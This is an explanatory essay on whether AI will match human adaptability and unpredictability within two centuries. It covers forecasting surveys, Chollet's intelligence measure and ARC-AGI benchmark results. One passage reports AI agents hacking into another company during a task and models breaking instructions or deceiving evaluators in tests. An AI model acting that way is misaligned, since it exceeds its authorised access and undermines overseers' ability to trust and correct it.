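# Will AI Match Human Adaptability and Unpredictability Within Two Centuries?

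## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, planning a journey or proving a theorem. Since the field began in the 1950s, its researchers have argued about whether and when such machines will match people at tasks in general, rather than only at particular ones. One long-range forecast is that by about 2226, AI systems will handle new situations as flexibly as people do and be as hard to predict.

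Before anyone can say how likely AI is to match human adaptability and unpredictability within two centuries, they have to define both traits, decide what counts as human level, and specify what has to happen in that time.

### The four parts of the claim

Adaptability is how efficiently a system learns to do well in situations that neither it nor its makers prepared for. A program may play chess better than anyone alive and still have very little adaptability. If a column is added to the board, the program may be useless until engineers rework it, whereas a person who took up chess last month can play some sort of game within minutes. Flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks, goals and methods without being rebuilt, is only one part of adaptability, because a machine could switch among a thousand stored skills and never learn a new one. A novel situation is one that differs from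 everything in a system's training or experience in a way that matters for what it should do. A new photograph of a cat differs from all earlier ones, but usually not in a way that changes what the system should do. Researchers have tried to turn these ideas into formal measures, with mixed success.

Unpredictability is how far a system's behaviour departs from the best forecast that a specified observer could make with specified information. A woman's sister may know what she will order in a restaurant when the waiter has no idea. An engineer who has a copy of a program and every input it will receive can in principle run the copy to find out what the program will do, while a user can only guess. Two people who disagree about whether an AI system is as unpredictable as a human may simply have different observers in mind. Unpredictability also comes in several kinds, and it is not an ability.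 A fair coin is harder to predict than most people are, but it has no abilities. The prediction that AI will match human adaptability therefore needs different evidence from the prediction that it will match human unpredictability, and one could come true without the other.

Human level means as good as people on the measure in question or, for unpredictability, as hard to predict. The standard always depends on which people are meant. The average adult is a much lower bar at chess than a grandmaster, and a research institute can do things that none of its members could do alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that AI progress would stall at exactly human level only if several separate obstacles all turned out to be hard blockers. With low confidence, it suggests that progress is more likely either to level off short of that point or to continue fairly smoothly into superintelligence, meaning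 AI well beyond the best human experts. It therefore makes sense to read "as flexibly as people do" as "at least as flexibly". That reading works less well for unpredictability, because a system that baffled everyone would be at least as hard to predict as a person, but not about as hard.

The two-century window runs from 2026 to 2226. The answer is yes if AI that matches human adaptability and unpredictability exists within that period, even if it is expensive, rare or illegal. For comparison, the field of AI is about seventy years old.

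### Could it, will it, does it already

Arguments about forecasts of this kind tend to mix up three questions. The first is whether a machine could ever match people, given unlimited time. This is a question about what is possible, and most of the arguments over it are arguments from principle. The second is whether a machine will do so by 2226, which also depends on engineering, money, politics and luck. The third is whether some systems already match people in some respects, which is a matter of measurement.

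The answers to these questions constrain one another only loosely. If no machine could ever match people, none will by 2226. But a person who is certain that a machine could may still think two hundred years is too short, or may expect governments to forbid the work or a war to end it. Evidence about present systems is also limited. A program that learns one family of puzzles faster than most adults proves that a machine can match people at those puzzles, but it proves little about whether one could run a kitchen or calm a frightened patient.

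Much of the disagreement comes from people answering the wrong question. "Today's systems still make absurd mistakes" is a fair reply to someone who thinks AI already matches humans, but a weak reply to someone talking about 2226. Similarly, "the brain is a physical object, so some machine could do what it does" is an argument that such a machine is possible, not about when one will exist.

### The systems in question

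Most of the AI systems now discussed in these arguments are built on language models. A language model is a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it calculates how probable each possible next fragment is. To write, it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The pick usually involves chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

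Training is the process that sets the numbers. A computer runs the model on a very large set of examples, compares its output with the correct continuation and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Later rounds reward outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. The numbers then usually stay fixed while people use the model, and anything it picks up during a task is stored in the text it is processing or in notes kept by other software. This matters for adaptability because it raises the question of what should count as learning.

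An AI agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes an instruction, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

Researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. During a test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and actions. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so a score measures the model and harness together.

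By late 2026, businesses were using AI agents to do market research, compare insurance plans and negotiate contracts with suppliers. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that agents had become reliable enough for such work but were still prone to errors. AI systems were also solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In the summer of 2026, however, about 700 agents inside OpenAI, one of the leading developers, hacked into another company while working on a problem. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions further reports of models that broke their instructions during testing or, in simulations, tried to deceive the people evaluating them.

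### What forecasters have been asked about

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of adaptability or unpredictability itself. Many forecasts cover related events, and three names for those events come up constantly.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many domains, at human level or better. When the online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, it defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Because it includes unfamiliar tasks,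 this definition is closer to adaptability than most. According to Playtech's article on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent of the researchers thought that AGI already existed and 3.9 percent (four people) thought that nobody could build it.

The French outlet Alliancy, in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, took the "already" answers as a sign of lasting disagreement over what AGI means and how mature it is. This probably explains some of the answers, but the poll did include a definition, and Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Clearer wording would therefore reduce the disagreement but not end it.

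The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from the surveys of AI researchers that the organisation AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." They were also told to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Over two centuries that is a large assumption, because it excludes from the forecast most of the ways the work might stop.

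The other milestone in these surveys is full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. As before, the definition requires only that such machines could be built, and it includes the jury exception. It omits the assumption of undisrupted science.

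On a plain reading, HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Yet respondents put FAOL many decades later, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording rules this out. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, under human direction and fact-checking.) Grace and colleagues do raise the possibility that some respondents misread the question as requiring deployment.

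HLMI also has an older, less demanding definition. In a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it means a system that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, adopted this definition in 2016. The AI Impacts definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A chart that combines forecast dates for the two definitions should note the difference.

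Forecasts of these events provide a fair amount of indirect evidence about the adaptability part of the claim for 2226. A machine that could do every task could presumably cope with an unfamiliar workplace, since that is also a task. But if "every task" means every task that people do now, engineers might get there by preparing a machine for each one in turn, at vast expense, and that machine could be unable to handle a new task. None of the three definitions mentions unpredictability.

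### Medians and tails

A forecast of this kind usually spreads probability over time rather than giving a single date. *F*(*t*) is the probability a forecaster assigns to the event having happened by year *t*. It starts near zero and can only rise. The median forecast is the year in which *F*(*t*) crosses one half, when the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The tail at a late date is the probability placed on still later dates or on never. For the two-century window, the tail is 1 − *F*(2226). If a forecaster gives "never" more than half of the probability, *F*(*t*) doesn't reach one half and there is no median.

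Two forecasters can give the same median date for human-level AI but disagree about how likely it is within two centuries, so the median alone is not enough to answer the question. Suppose that both give a median of 2060. One thinks that the main obstacles are already visible and gives a 97 percent chance by 2226. The other suspects that if current methods fail, nothing else will work for a very long time, and gives 65 percent.

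Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave even odds of HLMI, as that survey defined it, by around 2040 to 2050. In the most recent AI Impacts survey, answered in December 2024, the median was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, as the Hungarian outlet Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Sarma and colleagues find that prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power, centre on the 2030s. These differences would decide the answer if the deadline were 2050, but they hardly matter for a deadline of 2226, because every median falls before 2100. All of these forecasts therefore imply that the event is more likely than not within the window, and the remaining disagreement is about how much probability to put on dates after 2226 or on never.

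Some people think AI could well take more than two centuries to match the human brain. The economist Robin Hanson told IEEE Spectrum, in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, that computers as capable as the brain would take about a century if researchers manage to copy the workings of brains in software, and two to four centuries if they do not.

The AI Impacts data show that a median is a poor guide to the tail. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers, which had medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Under the survey's original method, which averages everyone's probabilities year by year, the combined forecast reaches 80 percent in 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. Both medians lie inside the window, but the probability falling after 2226 is less than a fifth for HLMI and between a fifth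 and a half for FAOL.

Averaging explains much of that. Most respondents' curves put FAOL near certainty by 2500, but a minority's stay low and bring the average down. Adamczewski's version uses the middle respondent's probability at each date, which reduces the effect of a minority of doubters, and it also pools the answers on HLMI and FAOL. It reaches 80 percent in 2103. He has very low confidence that the middle is a better choice than the average, and he advises against quoting the median year alone in any case.

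The survey also didn't ask anyone about 2226. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for dates no more than fifty years away, and the other half gave the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, entering "never" as a wait of 100 million years. Any figure for 2226 therefore comes mostly from fitted curves. The most direct evidence comes from the respondents who were asked when FAOL would be 90 percent likely. Their median answer was 100 years away, well within the two-century window, and roughly one in seven said 500 years or more.

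## What adaptability is and how it can be measured

In people, adaptability often goes along with skill, robustness and wide knowledge, so it is easy to confuse with them. A machine can have any of these without being adaptable at all, as a few extreme cases show.

### Skill, robustness and knowledge

A chess engine (a program that plays only chess) has almost no adaptability, but it does have skill, which is how well a system currently does a given task. Its programmers did the adapting when they studied the game and worked out how a machine could search through moves. A good engine is also robust, meaning that it keeps performing well when conditions vary in ways its makers allowed for. It plays well even in positions that have never come up before, but those positions all follow the rules its makers wrote in.

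A table that stored a good answer to every possible twenty-word question would have no adaptability. It could answer questions on any subject, but it would learn nothing from them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it would need 10^80 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will build one. If it existed, an examiner who could only send it short questions would never discover that it can't adapt, because it would already contain every answer. She would need a longer test, such as explaining an invented language over several pages and then asking for a translation. Real systems store far less, but a test of their adaptability is also informative only if they don't already contain the answers.

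A three-year-old with a new toy is close to the opposite case. She knows little, and after ten minutes she is still not very good with the toy. But without any preparation, she has found the latch, worked out that it sticks unless she pushes first, and started using the lid as a hat.

The hardest case is an expert who moves to another field, such as a heart surgeon who takes up beekeeping. She starts with a beginner's skill but probably improves faster than most beginners. She may be an efficient learner, or she may have had less to learn because she already had steady hands, some knowledge of biology and the habit of keeping records. We can't tell which from her progress alone, so a measure of adaptability has to account for what the learner already knew.

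*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) formally separates two of these ideas. It defines a system's "adaptive reach" as its average probability of success across a stated range of environments, and it treats efficiency separately because a system can be capable but inefficient, or efficient but narrow. The giant table would have enormous adaptive reach if the environments consisted only of short questions, so adaptive reach is not adaptability in the sense used here.

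### Chollet's definition

The idea that intelligence is the ability to learn, rather than the knowledge a person already has, is old. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes an early definition by the psychologist Woodrow, "the capacity to acquire capacity", and notes that schools tend to call children gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing a lot. The best-known attempt to turn this idea into a measure is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google.

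Chollet argues against scoring skill alone because developers can improve a system's performance on a task without making it any better at coping with something else. They can write their own understanding of the task into the program or train it on more data. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

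Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. In simplified form:

*I* = the average, over all tasks in the range, of *w* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

The weight *w* is how much it counts to reach the required level of skill on a task. The other three quantities are all measured against the same yardstick, the length of the shortest program that does the task at that level. (Computer scientists call this length the program's algorithmic complexity.)

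*P* stands for priors, the share of that shortest program that the system already has when it starts the task, whether its makers wrote it in or the system learned it in earlier training.

*E*, for experience, measures information rather than time or the number of attempts. It adds up the relevant information in the training data that the system does not yet have. A practice game that contains nothing new to the system does not increase *E*. Information that the system fails to absorb is counted again if it reappears.

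*GD*, or generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program needed for the real task that is still missing once you have the shortest program that performs as well as possible in the training situations. Chollet at one point describes it as the share that training explains, but his formula computes the share that training leaves unexplained, and only that reading makes a higher value mean a harder task. If the test merely repeats the training, *GD* is zero, and any system, including the giant table, scores zero however well it performs.

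The full version also averages over the different courses of training that could bring a system up to the required skill.

### Ten plays and ten thousand

Suppose two programs, A and B, learn a new card game and both end up winning 80 percent of the time, but A reaches that level after 10 plays and B after 10,000. They would tie on a leaderboard that ranks programs by win rate.

Suppose the shortest program that wins 80 percent of the time is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 200 of those bits (*P* = 0.2). Suppose also that practice leaves 40 percent of the program unexplained (*GD* = 0.4) and that *w* is 1. Each play contains 60 bits of relevant information that the player lacks. A takes in all 60, so its ten plays come to 600 bits and *E* is 0.6. Its score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5.

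B learns almost nothing from each play, so the next one again contains about 60 bits that it lacks. Over 10,000 plays, that adds up to 600,000 bits, so *E* is 600 and the score is 0.4 / 600.2, or about 0.0007. With these invented numbers, A is about 750 times as adaptable as B. B's score would probably be even lower, because 10,000 plays would cover more of the situations in the test, which would reduce *GD*.

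Counting plays would have given roughly the same result here, but it can be badly misleading. If A's makers had written those 600 bits into it beforehand, its ten plays would have told it nothing new. *E* would be zero, *P* would be 0.8, and the score would still be 0.5. So we can't tell from the score whether A learns quickly or its makers knew the game well. The tester has to settle that by picking games the makers could not have foreseen, and Chollet insists that the situations be new to the developers as well as to the system. *ARC-AGI Series*, a page by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark he designed, reduces the definition to "how quickly can you learn new skills?" That is a fair summary, but it leaves out the priors, and most disputes about particular systems are about those.

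The formula also ignores the time and energy that learning takes and the risk it involves, which Chollet mentions as possible refinements. Risk matters a good deal outside games, where a pilot whose engine catches fire has only one attempt at handling it. A machine that needs thousands of attempts could make them in a simulator, but only if it or somebody else already understood the situation well enough to build one.

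*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that a concept as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. That concession is enough for a forecast about adaptability.

### How new is new?

Some kinds of novelty are harder to adapt to than others. The easiest is a new instance of a known task, such as a chess player facing a new opponent or a speech recogniser processing an unfamiliar accent. This requires only robustness. A new task is harder because it requires a new skill. When the chess player first plays bridge, she has to learn the game, but someone tells her that it is a different game and usually explains the rules. An unannounced change in the rules of the world is harder still in one respect, because she has to detect it herself. If bishops started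 moving like knights halfway through a chess game, she would have to notice the change before she could adjust.

Chollet has a similar ladder, running from robustness through what he calls flexibility, which is coping with the unforeseen across a broad family of related tasks, to the handling of tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. (His "flexibility" is wider than the ability to switch tasks, goals and methods.)

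The most systematic work on unannounced changes came from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a testbed for physical reasoning, the programme counted a situation as novel if it violated a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of the external world. Novelty therefore depends on the agent. For example, a three-sided coin is novel only to an agent that expects coins to have two sides.

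In the SAIL-ON programme, some teams built generators of novelty for various domains, and others built agents to deal with that novelty. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, list the three abilities that the programme's experiments measured: detecting that something has changed, characterising the change, and accommodating it by behaving differently. Separate scores are useful because one agent may fail to detect a change, while another may detect it but fail to adjust its behaviour.

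A working group in the programme also sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments (called "rules" in some papers), goals and events. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines an environment-level novelty as a change that does not depend on any particular entity and may affect the entire task. The levels are only loosely a scale of difficulty. The same paper says that novelties of varying difficulty can arise at every level, and it does not settle which kinds are hard for which agents. *SAIL-ON*'s researchers later added grades of easy, medium and hard. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that these grades refer to how hard a novelty is to detect and accommodate. A small change in the rules may well be easier to handle than an entirely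 new task.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes one of the programme's agents, which played Monopoly. Without telling the agent, the testers could change a rent, add or remove a die, put extra sides on a die or load it. The agent kept a record of the values it expected. It could read some values directly from the state of the game, and it inferred others from the results of its actions, such as selling a property. For loaded dice, it updated its estimate of the odds of each number after every roll. When a value no longer matched the record, the agent put the new value into the function it used to judge positions and kept playing.

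The agent did cope with changed rules, but this shows less adaptability than it seems to. Although the agent didn't know what would change, its makers had decided in advance which quantities might change and how to detect each kind of change. It is hard to see how that design would have helped if the testers had replaced money with barter. By the definition used here, much of what the agent did was robustness, and the programmers had again done the adapting. A test of novelty has to include changes that the makers didn't expect either, which gets harder once the test's contents are published.

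### Scoring a profile of abilities instead

Another approach starts from the tests psychologists give people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10 percent of a total AGI score. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. In August 2026, the project page still gave scores for only those two models.

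One of the two places where learning appears is on-the-spot reasoning, which covers problems that a person can't solve from habit alone. It makes up 10 percent of the total score, most of which goes to deduction, induction, planning and working out what other people believe. What Hendrycks and colleagues call adaptation gets one percentage point, half as much as geometry. They measure it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to work out an unexplained rule for sorting cards, told only "right" or "wrong", and then find the new rule when it changes without warning. This is a small-scale version of the hardest grade of novelty. Making fewer than fifteen errors earns the point, which GPT-5 didn't get.

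The other place is long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it, which has a weight of 10 percent. Typical tasks are recalling yesterday's conversation or applying this week's new balance sheet format without a reminder. Both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, since such a system has to relearn its context in every interaction. Developers work around the problem by feeding the model very long stretches of text or attaching a search tool, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". They argue that these methods are costly and fail on work that builds on weeks of accumulated context.

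This is a good argument about efficiency and scale, but not about principle. People keep diaries and look things up, and this doesn't count against their memory as long as it works. If a system of notes let a machine use what it learned last month as well as a person can, the machine would have the ability that matters here. Still, the emphasis on memory fills a gap in the usual tests of Chollet's idea, which use puzzles that a system solves in one sitting. A system that forgets overnight has to take in the same information again each morning, so *E* in his formula keeps growing, and a ten-minute puzzle cannot detect this.

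The total score is a poor guide to adaptability, though. A system that retained nothing new and failed the card test could still reach 89 percent. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questions whether a system that can't carry anything from one session to the next should be called generally intelligent, and objects to giving memory the same weight as processing speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average, in which a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another point for point, with a family of averages that have an adjustable exponent. The lower the exponent, the more the weakest abilities reduce the result. In the geometric mean, where the exponent is zero, a single zero makes the whole score zero. The paper then combines the results over a range of exponents, and GPT-5's score drops to about 24 percent.

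Hendrycks and colleagues largely anticipated this complaint. They say that equal weights are one choice among many, that a single total can mislead, and that people should report the whole profile. That advice suits a forecast about adaptability, because a total combines informative scores, such as those on memory, induction and card sorting, with a score on world history that is hardly relevant.

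*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them. It also warns that Chollet's definition can become too narrow when a particular set of abstract puzzles is used to test for it, because the benchmark then measures skill at those puzzles. A system could fail the puzzles but run a kitchen well, or solve them and be unable to run a kitchen.

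### Can anyone measure it fairly?

People are specialised too, which is a problem for treating them as the standard of general ability. Chollet points out that people who look at a scatter of points on a page can find something close to the shortest route through all of them, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Human brains evolved in animals that needed to find short routes home and had no need to find the longest ones.

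Chollet accepts the point and defines intelligence as relative to a range of tasks. He thinks a useful measure for now should use tasks that people can do. This is the right reply for the forecast about 2226, because the claim is that AI will handle new situations as flexibly as people do, and the new situations people care about arise mostly in a human world. The drawback is that a machine might learn very efficiently in a domain where people are hopeless, such as ten-dimensional geometry, and the measure would not count it.

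A more technical objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. Roughly, they show that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods do equally well on average. Suppose two learners watch a string of zeros and ones and guess the next digit, one betting that the pattern so far will continue and the other that it will break. Every string in which the pattern continues is matched by another, identical up to that point, in which it breaks, so each learner is right exactly half the time over all possible strings. If adaptability meant doing well on every possible problem, nothing could be more adaptable than anything else.

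But nobody faces all possible problems. Almost all of those strings are noise, while the actual world has regularities, such as that bread that was nourishing yesterday tends to be nourishing today. A learner whose assumptions fit such regularities can beat one whose assumptions don't, across every task that anyone will ever face, and the theorems don't rule this out. Chollet gives a similar answer. The objection is still a reason to be wary of whoever picks the tasks, since a test made of coloured shapes favours creatures with eyes, and a test made of text favours language models. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* makes the choice of environments an explicit term in its formula, so that at least everyone can see it and argue about it.

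The objection I find least easy to answer in principle is usually put as a practical one: nobody can measure prior knowledge cleanly.

Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, which means that no program can find the length of the shortest program for every task. *P*, *E* and *GD* all depend on such lengths, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly for any real system. Language models add another difficulty, because they train on so much text that even their developers may not know whether a supposedly new game resembles something in it. People are no easier to measure, because an adult who picks up a card game in ten plays has already played other games for decades and has an evolved tendency to expect objects, causes and opponents.

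Chollet avoids this problem by controlling priors instead of measuring them. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of small puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after some transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that nearly all people have from early childhood: that objects persist, that agents pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and some basic geometry. If everyone starts with this knowledge, differences in the results should come from something other than priors. Chollet concedes that psychologists may not understand these early priors well, and that ARC may not capture them well and does not quantify generalisation difficulty.

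So the formula works better as a checklist of what to hold constant than as something to calculate, though it still allows rough comparisons. If two systems start from similar knowledge and one needs a thousand times as much experience as the other, no plausible error in estimating their priors will change which one ranks as more adaptable. But a difference between twelve plays and fifteen is probably too small to rank them.

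### Which humans?

The two approaches also compare machines with different kinds of people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes Chollet's human as an ordinary person facing a novel puzzle, judged by how little data they need rather than by the highest performance anyone can reach. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, but they say a score of 100 percent describes somebody who has mastered every ability on the list, not a typical graduate. On their induction tests, a system that does worse than the average person earns nothing, and full marks start at the 90th percentile, a level very few people reach in every ability.

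The average adult is the most natural standard for the forecast about 2226, because the claim concerns how flexibly people in general cope with new situations. An expert working in an unfamiliar field is a fair but demanding comparison. In her own field she is the wrong comparison, because she mostly shows skill there. A company or research institute is even more demanding, since it can deal with a new problem by hiring someone who has seen it before.

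People and machines also have to be tested under matching conditions, with the same instructions, the same chances to practise and comparable tools. If the machine may keep notes, the person should be allowed to as well. Researchers also have to decide whether to give both sides the same amount of time or the same amount of information. A program that plays 10,000 games in an hour may learn a game in the same time as a person, but it learns much more slowly if progress is measured per game. An employer may care only about the time if the machine can practise freely, but the number of tries matters when a situation happens only once.

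Neither ARC nor the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues require a body. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs, which is reasonable for a definition of cognitive ability. But much of what people adapt to is physical, such as a strange kitchen, an icy path or a patient who won't lie still, and a machine could match the average adult on every one of these tests without ever having faced such a situation.

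## How well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks

The longest record of AI systems facing problems that should be new to them comes from Chollet's puzzles. His original benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation he set up with Mike Knoop, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and a set of games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. The best systems at first scored close to zero on both later tests, but by November 2026 they scored above 95 percent on all three. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this reflects a rapid gain in adaptability or very thorough preparation.

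### Puzzles on coloured grids

In one of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, each example shows a black grid with green lines, some of which form closed loops, and a copy of the grid in which the inside of every loop is yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule from the examples and colour in a new grid correctly. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the test, which is a high standard but a very small sample.

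Programs did poorly on these puzzles for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that 913 teams entered the first competition in 2020. The winning program solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger helped little, but letting them work on a problem at length before answering did help. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps, reached 75 percent at about $200 a puzzle and 88 percent at more than $1,000. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), compares this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 75 percent a year later for 49 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name had reached 97.5 percent by July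 2026.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles take more steps to solve. The test-taker may have to apply several rules in order, or work out what a symbol stands for before the rule makes sense. People take about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 people with no special training and kept only those that at least two people had solved. It says that people can solve 100 percent of the benchmark because every puzzle met this standard, even if no one person solved them all.

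The released version of o3, which differed from the preview, scored 3.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. The winner of that year's competition, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reached 24 percent with a small model trained on artificially generated puzzles. In December, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 percent and a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers at 54 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent in July 2026.

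### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise explain only how to submit a move.

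One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer sees only coloured shapes and has to find out which one she controls, what the keys do, which other shapes are dangerous and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra handled this game in one set of trials, where it could run code. It first wrote a small program for finding its way through the maze, then one for combat and another for the patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

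Later levels of each game combine the rules of earlier ones, so a player who has learned nothing gets stuck. The designers also tried to stop practice on one game from helping much with another. To check this, they wrote the shortest program they could that solved two games and compared its length with the combined length of two separate programs. If the joint program was less than half as long, the games were probably too similar.

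The score measures how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For one level, it is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is roughly the median number taken by the people who finished that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25 percent, and an unfinished level gets zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths.

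Suppose a system matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47 percent. A system can earn up to 115 percent on a single level by beating people, but ARC Prize caps the game's score so that this can't make up for unfinished levels. The final result is the average over all games.

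At launch, the best score was 0.50 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6. Finishing just the first level of a five-level game as efficiently as people do earns 6.7 percent, and the designers deliberately made first levels easy. So the leading models of March 2026 either failed even those levels or needed far more moves than people.

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco, paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session and gave each candidate game to ten of them. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level. People who gave up have no effect on *h*, so a score of 100 percent represents the typical player among those who succeeded, rather than among everyone who tried. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.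 OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring rule makes a figure near that believable, because players lose points for giving up and the squaring increases the penalty for every detour.

If the standard is the average adult, then, a system can reach human level on these games with a score well below 100.

### Two harnesses, two very different scores

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. It scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. The table shows these results beside earlier ones. Scores on the public games are not directly comparable with scores on the hidden games, because the public games are easier.

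| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | hidden | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | hidden | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept | public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | hidden | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | hidden | 62.7% |
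| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | hidden | 99.9% |

The harnesses differ mostly in memory. Before each move, a model writes out private reasoning. When OpenAI looked into Sol's low scores, it found that the Standard harness threw this reasoning away after every action and kept only a record of moves with short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it became too long. The Provider Adapter does the same for Astra.

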